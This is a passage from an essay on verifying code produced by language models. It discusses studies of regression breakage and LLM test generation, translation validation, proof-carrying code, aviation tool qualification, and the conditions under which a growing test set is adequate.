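Old tests also catch many regressions when agents maintain code. In *SWE-CI* (2026), agents maintained code bases over many rounds of changes. Most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of these projects. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided this in more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, breakages tended to become more frequent in later rounds. The true number of regressions is probably higher, since a change can also break something that no test covers.

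Such a suite is less likely to catch new mistakes. Someone collecting tests from models that searched for literal text would have had no reason to include a malicious regular expression. If a generator makes only a limited set of mistakes, the suite will gradually cover them and b will fall, but the next version may make different ones. The suite also becomes weaker evidence if developers train the next model on it or let an agent see it.

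Some teams have a model write new tests for each version of the code. That model also changes, so claims about how to get good tests can go out of date within a year or two. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, reran four elaborate test-writing tools, most of which their developers had evaluated with GPT-3.5. With models from 2024, a simple request for tests, followed by up to five rounds of repair, reached a mutation score of 34% on six Java projects, while the best of the four tools reached 28%. The simple method needed about twice as many model requests as the tool that used the fewest, but fewer than the two that used the most. The comparison used coverage and mutation scores, which in earlier experiments were poor predictors of whether a particular suite finds real bugs.

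Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, studied what happens when a program changes and a model rewrites its tests from scratch. They began with short programs for which a model had written a complete set of passing tests. They then made small edits and had the same model write new tests for each edited program. The study covered eight models and 22,374 program variants.

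One of the original programs reads a number n and then n words, and counts how many different words there are. The researchers changed one line so that the program reads only n − 1 words. Given only the edited code, GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different words and an expected answer of 10. The edited program returns 9, so the test failed.

This was the usual pattern. After edits that changed behaviour, 23,977 of 119,163 new tests failed, and more than 99% of those would have passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on programs memorised in training instead of reasoning about the code they are given. But a model may also have inferred from the rest of the code that the program was meant to read all n words. The experiment treats each edit as a new requirement without telling the models. If the edit had been an accident, the failed test would have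 alerted the developer to the mistake.

Edits that left behaviour unchanged are easier to interpret. When the researchers renamed variables, added empty branches or inserted misleading comments, the average pass rate still fell from 100% to 79%. Some of this fall is probably a selection effect, because the study kept only programs for which a model's first test suite had passed completely. A second suite for the same unedited program would sometimes have failed too. The researchers had to run Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,155 Python programs to find enough that qualified.

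The evidence is clearest for keeping the old tests and letting the model add to them. When a model regenerated tests after an edit that didn't change the program's behaviour, only 18% of the tests in the old and new suites had a counterpart in the other suite that executed the same lines, and the new suites covered less of the code. A team that regenerates its tests along with its code therefore loses most of its old tests without equivalent replacements.

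### Checking each output

The history of the generator doesn't matter if an independent checker examines every program it produces. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed this approach for compilers in 1998 and called it *translation validation*. Proving a whole compiler correct is a huge task, and each change to the compiler can invalidate the proof, so they suggested proving after each run that the output program does the same thing as the input program.

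Suppose a compiler replaces a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n+1)/2. The validator receives both versions and tries to prove that they agree for every permitted n. If it succeeds, the user can rely on the new version, even if the compiler has bugs that this run didn't trigger. If the formula overflows for some large n where the loop doesn't, no valid proof exists, so the validator rejects the new version. A validator will sometimes reject a correct translation too, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs. The user can then use a simpler translation instead.

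The compiler can change every day without weakening this guarantee, as long as the validator stays the same. The method could work just as well when a language model translates a program into another language or rewrites it to run faster, because the old program serves as the specification. It can't check code written from a request in English, because the request has no exact meaning to compare the code with.

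George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, from 1997, checks code against a stated rule instead of an earlier program. A computer that receives code from a stranger publishes a safety policy, for instance that the code may read and write only certain parts of memory. The producer sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer computes from the code what has to be proved and then checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one. If somebody alters the code on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered code still obeys the policy.

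Under such a scheme, b is zero for the property in the specification, provided that the trusted base is sound. The formula then gives p/p, or 1, for any p above zero. A model that rarely writes a correct program wastes the team's time, but it doesn't make the programs that the checker accepts less trustworthy. If the model also writes the specifications, however, a new version may write weaker ones, and trust depends on the generator again.

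Aviation rules offer a similar choice but don't require proofs. DO-178C is the main standard for software in aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for the tools that developers use. When a tool replaces a required step, developers must either verify its output each time or *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it meets its own stated requirements. The more harm a fault could do, the more evidence they need. If a qualified tool changes, they have to analyse the effects and repeat the affected parts of the qualification.

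A current language model probably cannot be qualified as a code generator under such rules, because nobody can state in full what it must return for each request, and vendors replace it within months. The realistic option is to verify its output. In aviation, verification still consists largely of reviews and of tests derived from written requirements, so the rules accept testing as evidence, provided the evidence concerns the program that will fly.

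### When a growing test set is enough

Outside the few classes of program that a fixed suite can settle, such as polynomials of known degree, a growing test set can reasonably take the place of a guarantee under these conditions:

- The team tests the exact program it will use. Whenever the text changes, it runs the whole stored suite again, along with enough new random inputs to support the claim it wants to make.
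- The random inputs resemble those in real use, and nobody is searching for the ones that fail.
- The expected answers come from a source independent of the generator, and the oracle can detect the failures that matter.
- The generator hasn't seen the new inputs, and the team allows for the number of candidates it tried.
- The tolerable failure rate is high enough for the tests to reach in the time available.
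- Somebody will notice a failure in use, and the team can undo the damage and add the case to the suite.

A program that turns a shop's orders into a monthly report for its accountants could meet all of these conditions. The team can try it on years of past orders and check its totals against the bank's independent records. If a figure is wrong, they can correct it and add a new test. A proof might cost more than all the errors it would prevent, and it would need updating whenever the accountants wanted a different report.

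The message counter in Cryspen's library, which returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, fails several of the conditions. Ordinary tests never send that many messages, an attacker has a reason to, and nobody can make a message secret again once someone has read it. Adding a test after the discovery protects later versions but not the people whose messages were exposed. The same applies to software in which a single failure can kill, if the tolerable failure rate is far too low for tests to measure. Programs in which several threads share memory are also difficult to test, because their results can depend on timing as well as input, so the same test may pass a million times and then fail.

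Testing is least adequate when a model writes code and a computer runs it immediately. The program is new each time, so it has no earlier test results, and there may be only seconds to test it. If the code can do serious harm, the computer has to restrict what the code can do or check a proof that the code is safe before running it. Necula designed proof-carrying code for nearly the same situation, except that an unknown programmer wrote the code instead of a model.
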